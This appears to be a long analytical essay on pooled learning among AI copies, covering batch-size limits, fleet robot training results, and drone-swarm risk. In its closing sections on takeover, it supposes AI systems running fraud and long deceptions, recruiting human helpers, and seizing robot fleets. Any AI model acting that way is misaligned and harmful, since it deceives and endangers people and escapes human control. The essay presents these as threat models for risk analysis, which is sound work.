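At the critical batch size, training needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. At ten times that size, it needs only 1.1 times the minimum number of steps but 11 times the minimum amount of data. Even larger batches use more data and barely reduce the number of steps.

Suppose the skill in the earlier example takes at least a million hours of experience and at least 1,000 rounds of practice, and each copy practises for one hour per round. The critical batch size is then 1,000 copies.

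| Copies | Time needed | Total experience |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 hours | 1.1 million hours |
| 1,000 | 2,000 hours | 2 million hours |
| 10,000 | 1,100 hours | 11 million hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 hours | 1 billion hours |

With 10,000 copies, learning takes 1,100 hours instead of 100, so the system learns slightly more slowly than a person would. A hundred times as many copies would save only about four days. To learn much faster, the system needs shorter rounds. If a simulator could complete each round in a minute, 1,100 rounds would take about 18 hours.

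The limit is less severe when the system learns from records, such as text that people have already written. A developer can collect the records at once and train on them in many steps, so only computing time limits the speed. Learning by trial and error needs new attempts by the improved system in each round. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 such rounds a year, no matter how many people use Composer.

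### How large can a useful batch be?

McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from 20 images for a simple network that compresses pictures of house numbers to over 10 million game observations for a system that plays the complex team game Dota 2. The critical batch size usually rose at least tenfold during training, as the system mastered the easy parts and had to learn from subtler differences. It did not depend much on network size.

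This makes pooling less useful for some narrow systems than for general ones. On a simple task, a few dozen copies may gather all the experience the system can learn from at once, although such a task usually also needs less experience in total. A system learning a harder narrow task can use more experience at once. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports detection scores of 0.18 for a model trained with batches of 128 examples, 0.81 with batches of 1,024, and 0.85 with batches of 2,048. Doubling the batch size again did not improve the score.

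Recent measurements put the useful limit quite high for language models learning from existing text. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training partly trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, trying different batch sizes on each. The largest batch that did not slow learning was near zero at the start of training and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. They also found that the shortcut McCandlish and colleagues had proposed for estimating this batch size underestimated it by several orders of magnitude.

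Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Power Lines* that the critical size (Bc) grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. If Bc grows with the square root of Emin, then Smin, which is Emin ÷ Bc, does too. A system that needs 1,000 times as much data would therefore need about 32 times as many steps, even with unlimited copies. However, they compared longer and shorter training on similar text, so the rule may not hold between different skills or different kinds of learner.

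For trial-and-error training of language models, the limit is also in the thousands, if we count each attempt as one example. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a model with 30 billion weights on mathematics problems. The model learned about as much from each answer with anywhere from 512 to 8,192 answers per update, as long as they adjusted the step size. At 16,384 answers and above, this no longer held. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Two Clocks*, split each batch into eight parts and updated the model after each part. They estimated a critical size for the whole batch of about 9,000 answers when the updates were small and 2,000 when the updates were larger.

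If the critical size is about 8,000 attempts, the formula implies that going from 80,000 copies to a million would reduce the number of rounds by only about 8%. This weakens Steinhardt's argument from batches of millions of tokens. A single attempt at a task can run to thousands of tokens, so a batch of several million tokens may contain only about a thousand attempts. A million copies could fill many such batches, but each batch could start only after the previous update.

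The formula is only a rough guide. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that it fails under a now common training schedule, in which the step size stays constant for most of the training. Early on, larger batches needed more data to reach a given level, as the formula predicts, but later they needed less. The exact penalty for using too many copies is therefore uncertain, especially over long training, but a system cannot practise with abilities it has not yet learned, whatever the batch size.

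### Where extra copies teach little

Slow feedback makes learning difficult for the same reason. Cursor usually learns within an hour whether a user liked an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to take longer as the model takes on longer tasks. A system learning to run a year-long deception would get one round of results a year. A million copies could try a million variations in that year, and the best variations might be useful, but nobody could build on the results until the following year.

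Pooled learning helps less with rare events that affect every copy at once. If a certain machine fault occurs once in ten million hours of use, 10,000 copies watching separate machines will see one about every six weeks, far more often than a single copy would. But if 10,000 copies trade shares during a market crash, they may record it in great detail and still have only one example of how a crash begins.

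Practice is also harder when other people can interfere with it. Patel argues that AI has improved faster at coding than at operating websites partly because a developer can give a thousand copies the same coding problem. If a thousand copies practised on Amazon's checkout page, Amazon would detect and block them. A developer can build imitation websites instead, but this takes a lot of work. Robots face a similar problem because they must practise in the physical world or in an imperfect simulation.

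Lessons can go out of date when an opponent adapts. Suppose the fraud program needs five hours to collect results, retrain and release a new version, while the mail filter learns to block a new wording within two hours. Each new version then uses wording that the filter already blocks. More copies could collect the results faster, but they would not shorten the retraining, and their extra messages would give the filter more examples to learn from. Pooling helps against opponents who change more slowly than the copies learn, such as the many organisations that leave default passwords in place for years.

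When the steps of a task must come in order, few copies get to practise the later ones. Suppose a break-in has five stages and an untrained copy passes each stage one time in a hundred. Of a million copies, about 10,000 reach the second stage, 100 reach the third and one reaches the fourth. The group then has plenty of experience with the first stage and probably none with the last. It can master the stages one by one, but that takes at least several rounds of learning in sequence.

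A system that never succeeds may have nothing to learn from. In their mathematics experiments, Li and colleagues at Tencent trained a model by comparing better and worse answers to the same problem. They removed the problems that the model never solved, because equally wrong answers do not show which way to change the weights. The fraud program would learn to write better messages from its ten thousand daily successes, but it would always fail the bank's telephone check, and a million identical failures would teach it no more about passing the check than one.

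## Can robots that share experience learn to see and move well?

Robots are a hard test for pooled learning because most of their experience has to come from the physical world, where events can't be sped up. If thousands of clumsy robots can become skilled by pooling their practice, one robot's failures today are a poor guide to what the fleet will do next year. This matters because people who think a clumsy system could not do much harm usually assume that it will stay clumsy.

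### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult at checkers or on intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this contrast Moravec's paradox. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the example that people find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at picking out the cats until the 2010s.

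Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to refine these skills, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. The older skills feel easy because they are mostly unconscious, which also makes them hard for an engineer to describe and rebuild.

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the resampling study described earlier, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the idea. He thinks it reflects which problems AI researchers found worth working on and doesn't predict which ones will be hard for AI. If he is right, robots may be clumsy partly because they have had less data and attention than chatbots, and both can change.

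Some evidence suggests that movement needs larger networks than one might expect. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a 2025 report by the robot-model developer Generalist, compares networks of several sizes trained on recordings of physical tasks. Networks with 6 billion and 7 billion weights kept improving with more recordings, but one with 1 billion soon stopped. Language researchers had seen this happen only in networks about a hundredth as large. A tiny network run on each of many cheap machines may therefore be too small to absorb what the fleet has learned.

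### Google's robot arms

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes an early test of pooled experience on real robots. Between 6 and 14 robot arms at Google were set up in front of bins of household and office objects, each with a two-finger gripper and an over-the-shoulder camera. In two months, the arms made about 800,000 attempts to pick up an object. One arm would have needed between one and a little over two years to make as many.

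The arms shared a neural network that took a camera image and a possible movement of the gripper, and estimated the chance that the movement would end in a successful grasp. At first the arms moved at random, which worked 10% to 30% of the time. After each attempt, the arm checked its own result by testing whether its fingers had closed completely and by comparing pictures of the bin before and after it dropped whatever it was holding. Levine and colleagues pooled the attempts from all the arms and updated the network four times during the experiment. The arms used the latest version for about half of all attempts. By the end, they succeeded around 70% of the time. People only had to switch the system on and change the objects.

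In tests on unfamiliar objects, an arm used the network to compare dozens of possible movements two to five times a second, so it could correct itself as it moved. It failed on 17.5% of its first 30 grasps. A hand-designed system failed on 50.8%, and a version that used the same data but looked only once, before moving, failed on 33.7%.

Levine and colleagues also trained the network on only the earlier part of the data.

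| Share of the attempts used | Failures in the first 30 grasps |
|---|---|
| 12% | 47.5% |
| 25% | 36.7% |
| 50% | 25.0% |
| 100% | 17.5% |

Failures fell by between 23% and 32% with each doubling of the data, partly because the later attempts were more informative. They succeeded more often, and each had up to ten steps instead of two.

The arms' cameras sat at slightly different angles and their fingers wore down unevenly, so the network could not come to rely on the quirks of one machine. Physical copies therefore bring some variety even when they all run the same weights. But the variety was limited. All the bins were flat, and Levine and colleagues thought the skill was unlikely to work on shelves, in narrow spaces, or on a very different robot.

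### How skill grows with data

Most developers now train a general model on a large collection of recordings and then adapt it to particular tasks, instead of starting with random movements. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) says that models for many tasks usually train on 1,000 to 10,000 hours of recordings or more, and that researchers still understand little about how much is necessary. About 1,000 demonstrations can be enough for a model that does a single task.

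Much of the newest data comes from people, not robots. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on first-person video of people using their hands, then tested them on a real robot. Average task completion rose from 30% with 1,000 hours of video to 71% with 20,000 hours, or about 9.5 percentage points per doubling, with no sign of levelling off. Gains must slow as the score nears 100%, so a perfect score would take more than the roughly 170,000 hours this pace implies.

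*Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) found that performance levelled off as training data increased, in robots that threw away rubbish and fetched drinks. According to its fitted curve, doubling the number of different objects in the training data closed about 40% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Early data therefore brings large gains, but the last few percent require much more data.

*Teach and Grow* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that new objects and surroundings often teach a robot more than further examples of the same situation. According to *The Curse of Precision* (2026), breadth and precision improve separately. A robot that has seen many kitchens may cope better with a new one, but its precision still depends on how much data it has about the handling itself. A fleet spread across a thousand homes would therefore learn a lot about unfamiliar rooms, but perhaps not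 much about precise tasks such as threading a needle.

Training a robot's controller on several types of body can help it control new ones. In simulation, researchers have trained walking controllers on about 1,000 different bodies, with two, four or six legs. Adding more bodies improved the controllers' performance on unfamiliar bodies more than adding more data from a few bodies did. A fleet of different robots may therefore be able to share at least part of what it learns.

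*Teach and Grow* also points out that most of this research does not cover robots that keep learning after deployment. It measures instead how a robot improves beforehand, or how extra computation helps it in a single attempt.

### Fleets that share one policy

Experiments in 2026 began to fill that gap. In each, a group of robots ran the same policy, the program that turns camera images, joint positions and a written instruction into movements. The robots sent their experience to a central computer, which updated the policy and sent it back while they worked.

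*SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, used ten two-armed robots to restock groceries, fold laundry and assemble boxes. A person took control when a robot was about to fail, and the central computer trained the policy on these corrections and the robots' own attempts. After three hours, success rates on the three kinds of task were between 94% and 98%. A separate test varied the number of robots restocking groceries.

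| Robots | Success after three hours | Time to reach 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 174 minutes |
| 2 | 88.7% | 127 minutes |
| 4 | 92.5% | 72 minutes |

Four robots reached 80% success 2.4 times as fast as one, but they used about 65% more robot time in total. Some of their experience was therefore redundant, as we would expect from the general mathematics of pooling.

Practice also taught the policy things that demonstrations did not. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised one model's success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, whereas three hours of practice raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. A practising robot runs into its own mistakes, including some that a demonstrator would not foresee. However, models that had learned from less data beforehand still performed worse than the others after practice. Fleet learning improved what the robots could already do, so the results are less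 encouraging for a system that starts out very weak.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 AgiBot robots. In four hours, the fleet collected about 60 robot-hours of experience. The policy's average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations and 0.88 for the same method without practice on the fleet. On the four grocery tasks, where the robot had to find the requested item among others, success rates were between 97% and 100%.

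The other four tasks were brewing tea, mixing cocktails, making fruit juice and packing shoes, and the score for these was an average over their steps. If a score of 0.91 meant that each step independently worked 91% of the time, a robot would complete all of a seven-step task only about half the time. The real rate is probably higher, because Wang and colleagues gave half marks for steps that a robot completed imperfectly or on a second try.

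### Ninety-six robots

The largest of these experiments is reported in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026). It also used AgiBot machines, but trained a separate policy for each of five tasks. People first taught the robots with demonstrations, which gave an average success rate of 36.3%. They then corrected the robots during work, which raised the average to 81.0%. After that, the robots learned only from their own attempts.

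When a robot failed, the system took the few seconds before the failure and searched the whole fleet's successful runs for similar moments. It then trained the policy more heavily on what the successful robots had done next. On the phone-packing task with 16 robots, this method raised the success rate from 79.2% before practice to 86.7%. Pooling the robots' attempts without the search lowered it to 64.2%.

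| Task | Robots in training | After human teaching | After the robots' own practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and moving the phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

Each figure comes from 120 attempts by two robots that had not helped collect the data and became skilled only by receiving the weights.

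Increasing the number of robots from 16 to 96 cut the failure rate in phone packing from 13.3% to 1.7%. With only eight robots, practice made the policy worse, both on this task and on the stool, perhaps because so few robots did not produce enough varied successes to learn from. In that sense, the fleet had to reach a certain size before practice helped. But every robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also had more data, and eight robots might have improved too if they had practised for longer.

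The trained policies also did better than people operating the robots by remote control, who averaged about 81% on the same tasks. Those people would surely have packed a phone more reliably with their own hands.

People still did a lot of the work. Operators marked every attempt as a success or failure and put the objects back for the next one. In one day's run, the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, or about 24 a minute. A robot or group of robots broke down every 22 minutes on average, although breakdowns took up only 1.3% of total robot time. Google's arms could detect whether a grasp had succeeded, so they needed far less help. A fleet can practise with little human help if its machines can detect whether they have succeeded and can start again without anyone putting the objects back.

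These robots are closer to narrow systems than most language-model agents are, since each policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* did one job. But the policies all started from a model with broad earlier training, and all three experiments used robots from one manufacturer. The experiments show that pooling experience can make a fairly capable robot reliable at a chosen task. A robot with almost no earlier training might gain much less.

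### Practice in simulation

Simulation avoids much of this labour. A simulator can run thousands of robots side by side, where no parts break and nobody has to put objects back. If 4,000 simulated robots practise at normal speed, together they gain about five and a half months of experience in an hour. Running the simulator faster also shortens each round of practice.

Skills learned in simulation can fail on a real machine. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) writes that simulated practice works well for flying, walking and backflips but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. When a gripper touches something, the result depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes from one spot to the next. Nobody can measure these precisely enough to simulate them, and an error of less than a millimetre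 can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Adding simulated copies does not correct such an error, because they all practise with the same wrong physics. A developer can give each simulated robot slightly different friction and mass, so the policy learns to handle a range of conditions. That helps if the real conditions fall within the range, but not if the simulator leaves out an effect that matters. The method is therefore better suited to keeping a drone in the air than to fastening a button with a robot hand.

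### Brooks on touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that most companies training human-shaped robots are collecting the wrong data. They rely mainly on video of people at work, which does not record what the hands feel. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles and takes about four times as long, even though she can still see the match and feel the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

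Learning from raw data has already worked for speech, images and text, but Brooks argues that engineers had first found ways to record and transmit each of these so that people elsewhere could hear, see or read it. He says they learned from this work what the data had to contain, and that nobody has yet done the same for touch. He also doubts that a robot should learn to go directly from what it senses now to what it does next, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

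If Brooks is right about touch, pooling experience cannot solve the problem, because a million robots without touch sensors would collect a million recordings with no touch data. The robots would first need hands with touch sensors.

The results from 2026 count against a strong version of this argument. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robots learned to push a plug into a power strip with 97.5% success using only cameras and the positions of their joints. Brooks accepts that sight can be enough for some tasks, such as folding towels, where errors of a centimetre or more don't matter, but a plug needs closer alignment. Cameras and practice can evidently replace touch in more cases than his essay suggests, at least when the robot meets the same kind of plug and socket each time. How far this extends to loose, slippery or hidden objects is unclear.

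In September 2025, Brooks expected the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Six months earlier, according to Scientific American, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had said that useful humanoids were a few years away. Both have a commercial interest, since Brooks's company makes wheeled robots for warehouses and Nvidia makes chips for AI.

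### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Goldberg objects that robots have too little training data. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. Robots need video with the matching motor commands, and the largest such collection he knew of in 2025 held about one year of data. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take 100,000 years. Ordinary video doesn't fill the gap, because software cannot yet recover exact three-dimensional movements from it.

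Copies could in principle close the data gap quickly. A hundred thousand robots working day and night would record 100,000 years of data in one year. But Goldberg notes that most factory robots repeat the same few movements, so their recordings contain little that is new. He would rather use conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for paid work with varied objects, and let them collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data this way in four years, while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. He gives Waymo's robot taxis as another example.

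Generalist replied in its 2025 report, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company had recorded 270,000 hours of physical tasks and was adding more than 10,000 a week. On 16 sets of tasks, prediction errors kept falling as the data grew, and on the tasks shown in detail they followed a power law. By April 2026, Generalist had more than half a million hours, or about 57 years, which is still less than a thousandth of Goldberg's figure.

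The robot model GEN-1's general training used no robot data, only recordings from devices that people wore while they worked. About an hour of robot data per task was then enough to adapt it. GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The company's previous model averaged 64% on these tasks, and a model without the general training averaged 19%.

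Generalist reported these results itself, on tasks it chose, and says GEN-1 does not reach 99% on everything it has tried. The results still suggest that a robot can master a simple task with far less than 100,000 years of data. Goldberg's figure may be more accurate for a robot that can do anything a person can. He thinks such robots will eventually become common, so he and Generalist mostly disagree about how long that will take.

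### What robots could do reliably in late 2026

By late 2026, the best robots could do a practised task at a table or shelf with a success rate of about 93% to 99%, and some ran for more than an hour without help. They could find a named item among many others, handle cloth, and recover from some of their mistakes. But at these rates, a robot that works continuously still fails often. One that takes three minutes to pack a phone and succeeds 98.3% of the time fails about once every three hours on average. One that folds a box in 12 seconds with 99% success fails about every 20 minutes.

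Robots were much less dependable when the task was new or required high precision, or when nobody was there to reset the scene. *Learning from Fleet Experience* left mixed fleets, a wider range of tasks and longer periods of work to future research. Simulation had greatly improved robots' walking, but in 2025 Brooks still advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot because it might fall on them.

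Robots that share experience can therefore overcome their clumsiness, at least on a task that they can together practise thousands of times and where each attempt clearly succeeds or fails.

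## Can machines that see and move badly still do serious harm?

Robots that pool their practice can master a chosen task, but they are still clumsy at other tasks, and many AI systems have no body. According to the objection from embodiment, such systems cannot seriously threaten humanity, however many there are. To defeat people permanently, they would have to hold territory, run power stations and factories, and repair their own machines once people stopped doing it for them. Even a million copies could not run a factory if none of them could find its way around the building.

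Paul Scharre, who helped write the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, said in a Council on Foreign Relations podcast that robots building other robots and launching them on their own were not a near-term prospect. He said that "at some level a human is always involved".

Poor sight and movement are a stronger reason to doubt that machines could keep lasting control than to doubt that they could cause destruction. A single clumsy act may be enough to damage a power station, but running one takes many correct actions every day.

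### Harm without a body

A system does not need a body to do serious harm, because cyberattacks, fraud and influence campaigns need only a network connection. They can also have physical effects, as when ransomware at a cloud provider stopped deliveries of frozen food in Japan.

But such attacks usually leave buildings, machines and skilled staff in place, and the staff can restore the service or work around it. To cause a lasting catastrophe, the copies would have to keep essential services down for longer than people could cope without them, and none of the attacks described earlier came close to doing that.

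### Acting through people and connected machines

A system without a body can get people to act for it. The fraud program already does this when a victim sends money, and running many copies helps it find willing people. Suppose one person in 100,000 would run errands for an anonymous employer without asking questions. A program that contacts ten million people would find about 100 of them. But if each helper has a 1% chance of going to the police, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. The helpers also supply the skills the program lacks, so the harm depends on what they know and are willing to do.

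In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, the risk researcher Alexey Turchin argues that if an army of robots already existed, the program that turned it against people could be very simple, because the robots' makers would already have solved the hard problems of seeing and moving. The program would only have to give the order. Robots also wouldn't report such an order to the police, as a person might.

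Taking control of a fleet of machines could make a weak system dangerous, but extra copies would help only in getting past the fleet's security. The machines also have to be switched on and within reach. A drone in storage, for example, does nothing until somebody charges and launches it. The risk is therefore greater for fleets that work all day under central control, such as robot taxis.

### Turchin's drone model

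Crude machines may also do serious harm if there are enough of them. If nine drones in ten fail, an attacker can send ten times as many. Armed drones are the best test because they have been used in large numbers in two recent wars.

Turchin began with a deliberately simple model. Each drone destroys itself and can kill at most one person, every drone works, and nobody defends against them. Small drones with cameras cost as little as $30 in 2018, and he rounded the world's population up to 10 billion:

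10 billion × $30 = $300 billion

Turchin thought even a superpower could not afford this, and it leaves out most of the difficulties. A small drone's battery lasts about ten minutes, which limits its range to one or two kilometres, so larger vehicles would have to carry the drones close to their targets. Turchin expected these vehicles to cost even more than the drones. If each drone weighed 100 grams, 10 billion of them would weigh a million tonnes. The drones would also have to keep working for days or years, in bad weather, with moving parts that wear out.

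Turchin expected defences to raise the number of drones needed only slightly. He assumed that an attacker would need hundreds of drones for each person in a bunker, warship or defended base. But only a few million people have such protection, so this adds about a billion drones to the 10 billion.

He then looked for ways to make the total affordable, assuming that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on one weapon, which allows $10 per drone. Mass production might bring the price down to about $1.30 per drone. By the rule he used, making a thousand times as many units cuts the cost of each one sevenfold, or about 18% with every doubling of production.

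Turchin concluded that autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk under four conditions:

1. Artificial general intelligence arrives late compared with narrow AI and cheap manufacturing.
2. Drones become extremely cheap, at less than $1 each.
3. Defences against drones lag behind the drones.
4. Military powers come to treat swarms as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians.

He still thought drones alone were unlikely to cause human extinction, and put the chance at about 1%. He thought they were much more likely to contribute, alongside other weapons, to the collapse of civilisation in a world war.

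The first condition is needed because a more capable system would probably be the greater danger if it came first. This condition looks harder to meet now than in 2018. General models have improved very quickly since then, while small attack drones in Ukraine cost $300 to $400 each, according to Just Security, at least ten times Turchin's starting price. These drones are more powerful than his, but 10 billion of them would cost $3 trillion to $4 trillion.

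### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, released *Slaughterbots*, a fictional video in which terrorists use swarms of tiny drones that recognise and kill chosen people. Jones (2021) sets out the institute's argument about scale in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*. An army that buys twice as many guns must also recruit twice as many soldiers to fire them. With fully autonomous weapons, the harm would depend only on the number of weapons, because one person could activate them all.

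Anthony Aguirre, also of the institute, builds on this in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, where he defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that a single person can use to kill many people directly, with very little support from others. He thinks mass production could bring the price of a small lethal drone down to $100. If half the drones succeed and delivery doubles the cost, each death costs $400, and 100,000 deaths cost $40 million. A nuclear attack on a major city might kill a similar number, but nuclear weapons cost billions to develop.

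Scharre answered the video within weeks. He called it "very much science fiction" in an article that his think tank reproduces in part as CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes more of it. Scharre accepted that the technology existed and that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. What he disputed was the scale of the attacks, which rests on four assumptions:

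- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence exists.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks.

He found these questionable at best. He wrote that militaries were already working on ways to shoot down, jam or catch small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the video. According to Turchin, the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues replied that countries may have good reason to build large drone armies, that defence is difficult, and that terrorists could obtain the weapons.

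Maas, Matteucci and Cooke examined the dispute in a book chapter on military AI. They counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people across several regions within a few years. Aguirre estimated that drones could do that for $400 million. But Maas and colleagues pointed out that the countries most able to build such a swarm already have other weapons of mass destruction, which cost roughly as much for the same amount of harm. They also doubted that industry could supply enough drones. A 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases of attack drones at only about 2,000 over the following decade. Much smaller drones would be easier to make in large numbers, but could not fly far or carry much.

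Maas and colleagues also gave reasons why these barriers might fall. Governments that expected a major war could expand production quickly, which would lower prices. Each drone could carry a weapon that kills many people, although the supply of those weapons would then be the limit. They thought that swarms might one day kill as many people as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but were unlikely to kill a million in the near future.

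### Production and pilots

The war in Ukraine has since removed most of the doubt that drones can be produced in large numbers. *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026) reports that Ukraine made more than 4 million drones in 2025 and aims to make more than 7 million in 2026. Independent estimates for 2026 are lower, at 5 to 6 million (Kyiv Post, 2026). The 2019 forecast was a poor guide to how many armed drones a country at war would build, though it probably covered only larger military aircraft.

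Russian figures are less certain. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's General Staff, Russia plans to make more than 7 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before. That implies about 4 million in 2025, twice the Institute for the Study of War's estimate. Even if Russia and Ukraine each made 7 million drones a year, they would together need about 700 years to make Turchin's 10 billion.

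Most of these drones still depend on people. Each FPV drone has its own pilot, who flies it using a headset that shows live video from its camera. Some drones can continue without the radio link, but the Council on Foreign Relations describes this as happening after a human has chosen the target. The KSE Institute (2025), a research body in Kyiv, reports that Ukrainian firms are adding target recognition and coordination between drones, which reduces the crews' work.

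Most drones in use still need pilots, so Jones's claim that harm depends only on the number of weapons is not yet true of them. The need for pilots matters most when many drones have to act at once. If each pilot flies ten drones a day, about 820 pilots can use 3 million drones in a year, but an attack with 100,000 drones within an hour would need close to 100,000 pilots, unless software replaced them.

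Even a little autonomy can make drones much more effective. *Engines of war* cites figures from the US think tank CSIS, which found that pilots hit their target with 10% to 20% of drones, while software that guides the last part of the flight can raise this to 70% to 80%. An army that needed five to ten drones per hit would need only one or two. The software is narrow, since it only has to keep a chosen object in view, and its owner can copy it to every drone. But the gain comes from making each drone more accurate, which reduces the number of drones an army needs.

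### How many drones get through?

Long-range drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed are closer to a large group of weak copies. They mostly fly to a target chosen before launch, so they need no pilot in flight, and many detect little of their surroundings. Defenders stop most of them.

| Drones | Period | Number | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian drones, United Arab Emirates | to 4 March 2026 | 941 | 93% |
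| Russian long-range strike drones, Ukraine | October 2026 | 6,473 | 75% |
| Russian long-range drones and decoys, Ukraine | 22–28 November 2026 | over 1,900 | 83% |
| Russian short-range attack drones, Ukraine | 29 October – 4 November 2026 | 7,947 | 91% |

The figures come from Military Times (2026), UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and its later report *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*, and Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). All are the defenders' own counts, and defenders have an interest in reporting success. But a drone that nobody shoots down may still crash or miss.

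Ukraine's attacks on Russia have had similar results. About 10% of its long-range drones reach their targets, according to a study by the British defence institute RUSI, summarised in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Russia has too many scattered sites to defend them all, and a few drones can start a large fire at a site that holds flammable material.

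An attacker needs far fewer weapons to get past air defences if the weapons are faster. Ukraine stopped only 8% of Russia's ballistic and hypersonic missiles between September and November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). In October, Ukraine stopped 89% of ordinary Shahed-type drones. At those rates, Russia has to launch about eight ordinary drones for every missile to get the same number through.

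### Saturation

A defence can stop only so many drones at once because it has a limited number of radars, guns, interceptors and crews. Suppose a city's defences can engage 100 drones in one attack and stop 90% of those they engage.

| Drones in the attack | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 200 | 90 | 110 |
| 400 | 90 | 310 |

For attacks of up to 100 drones, the number that get through is proportional to the size of the attack. Beyond that, the defence is saturated and every extra drone gets through, so 11 times as many get through when the attack doubles from 100 to 200. This is a simple example of a population threshold, since the drones are no better than before and do not have to communicate.

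Real defences rarely fail so abruptly, and defenders can add capacity. Russia's attacks with the faster, jet-powered Shaheds and Ukraine's defences against them have grown at the same time. Russia launched about 350 of these drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. Yuriy Ignat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, gave interception rates for the following months in UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones*.

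| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share shot down | Not shot down |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,500 | 40% | 900 |
| August | 2,800 | 60% | 1,100 |
| October | about 3,900 | 66% | about 1,300 |
| Late November, as a monthly rate | about 4,800 | 77% | about 1,100 |

The October number is calculated from the month's total and the separate interception rates for jet-powered and ordinary drones. The last row scales up figures from a single week, when 255 jet drones and about 70 others got past the defences, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). Ukraine's defences improved throughout, but more jet drones got past them in October than in July because Russia launched so many more. Ignat said that his forces were gaining experience but not receiving more weapons, and that even five to ten hits for every hundred drones could do serious damage.

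Launching large numbers of drones had been less effective in the spring. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia launched more and more ordinary drones until May, when it sent 2,500 in one week. Ukraine responded with large numbers of interceptor drones, which fly into the attackers, and Russian launches then fell noticeably. Russia regained the advantage that summer with a faster drone. A narrow system that could only launch more of the same machine could not have done this, because engineers had to design the new drone and factories had to build it.

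### The cost of attack and defence

Cheap drones can also exhaust a defence over weeks. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran launched thousands of drones and missiles at the Gulf states. According to IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles*, a Shahed drone costs about $20,000 and intercepting it with a Patriot missile costs nearly $4 million, about 200 times as much. The Gulf states therefore used fighter aircraft where they could and saved the Patriots for when other measures failed, according to The Irish Times' *'It's not sustainable'* (2026).

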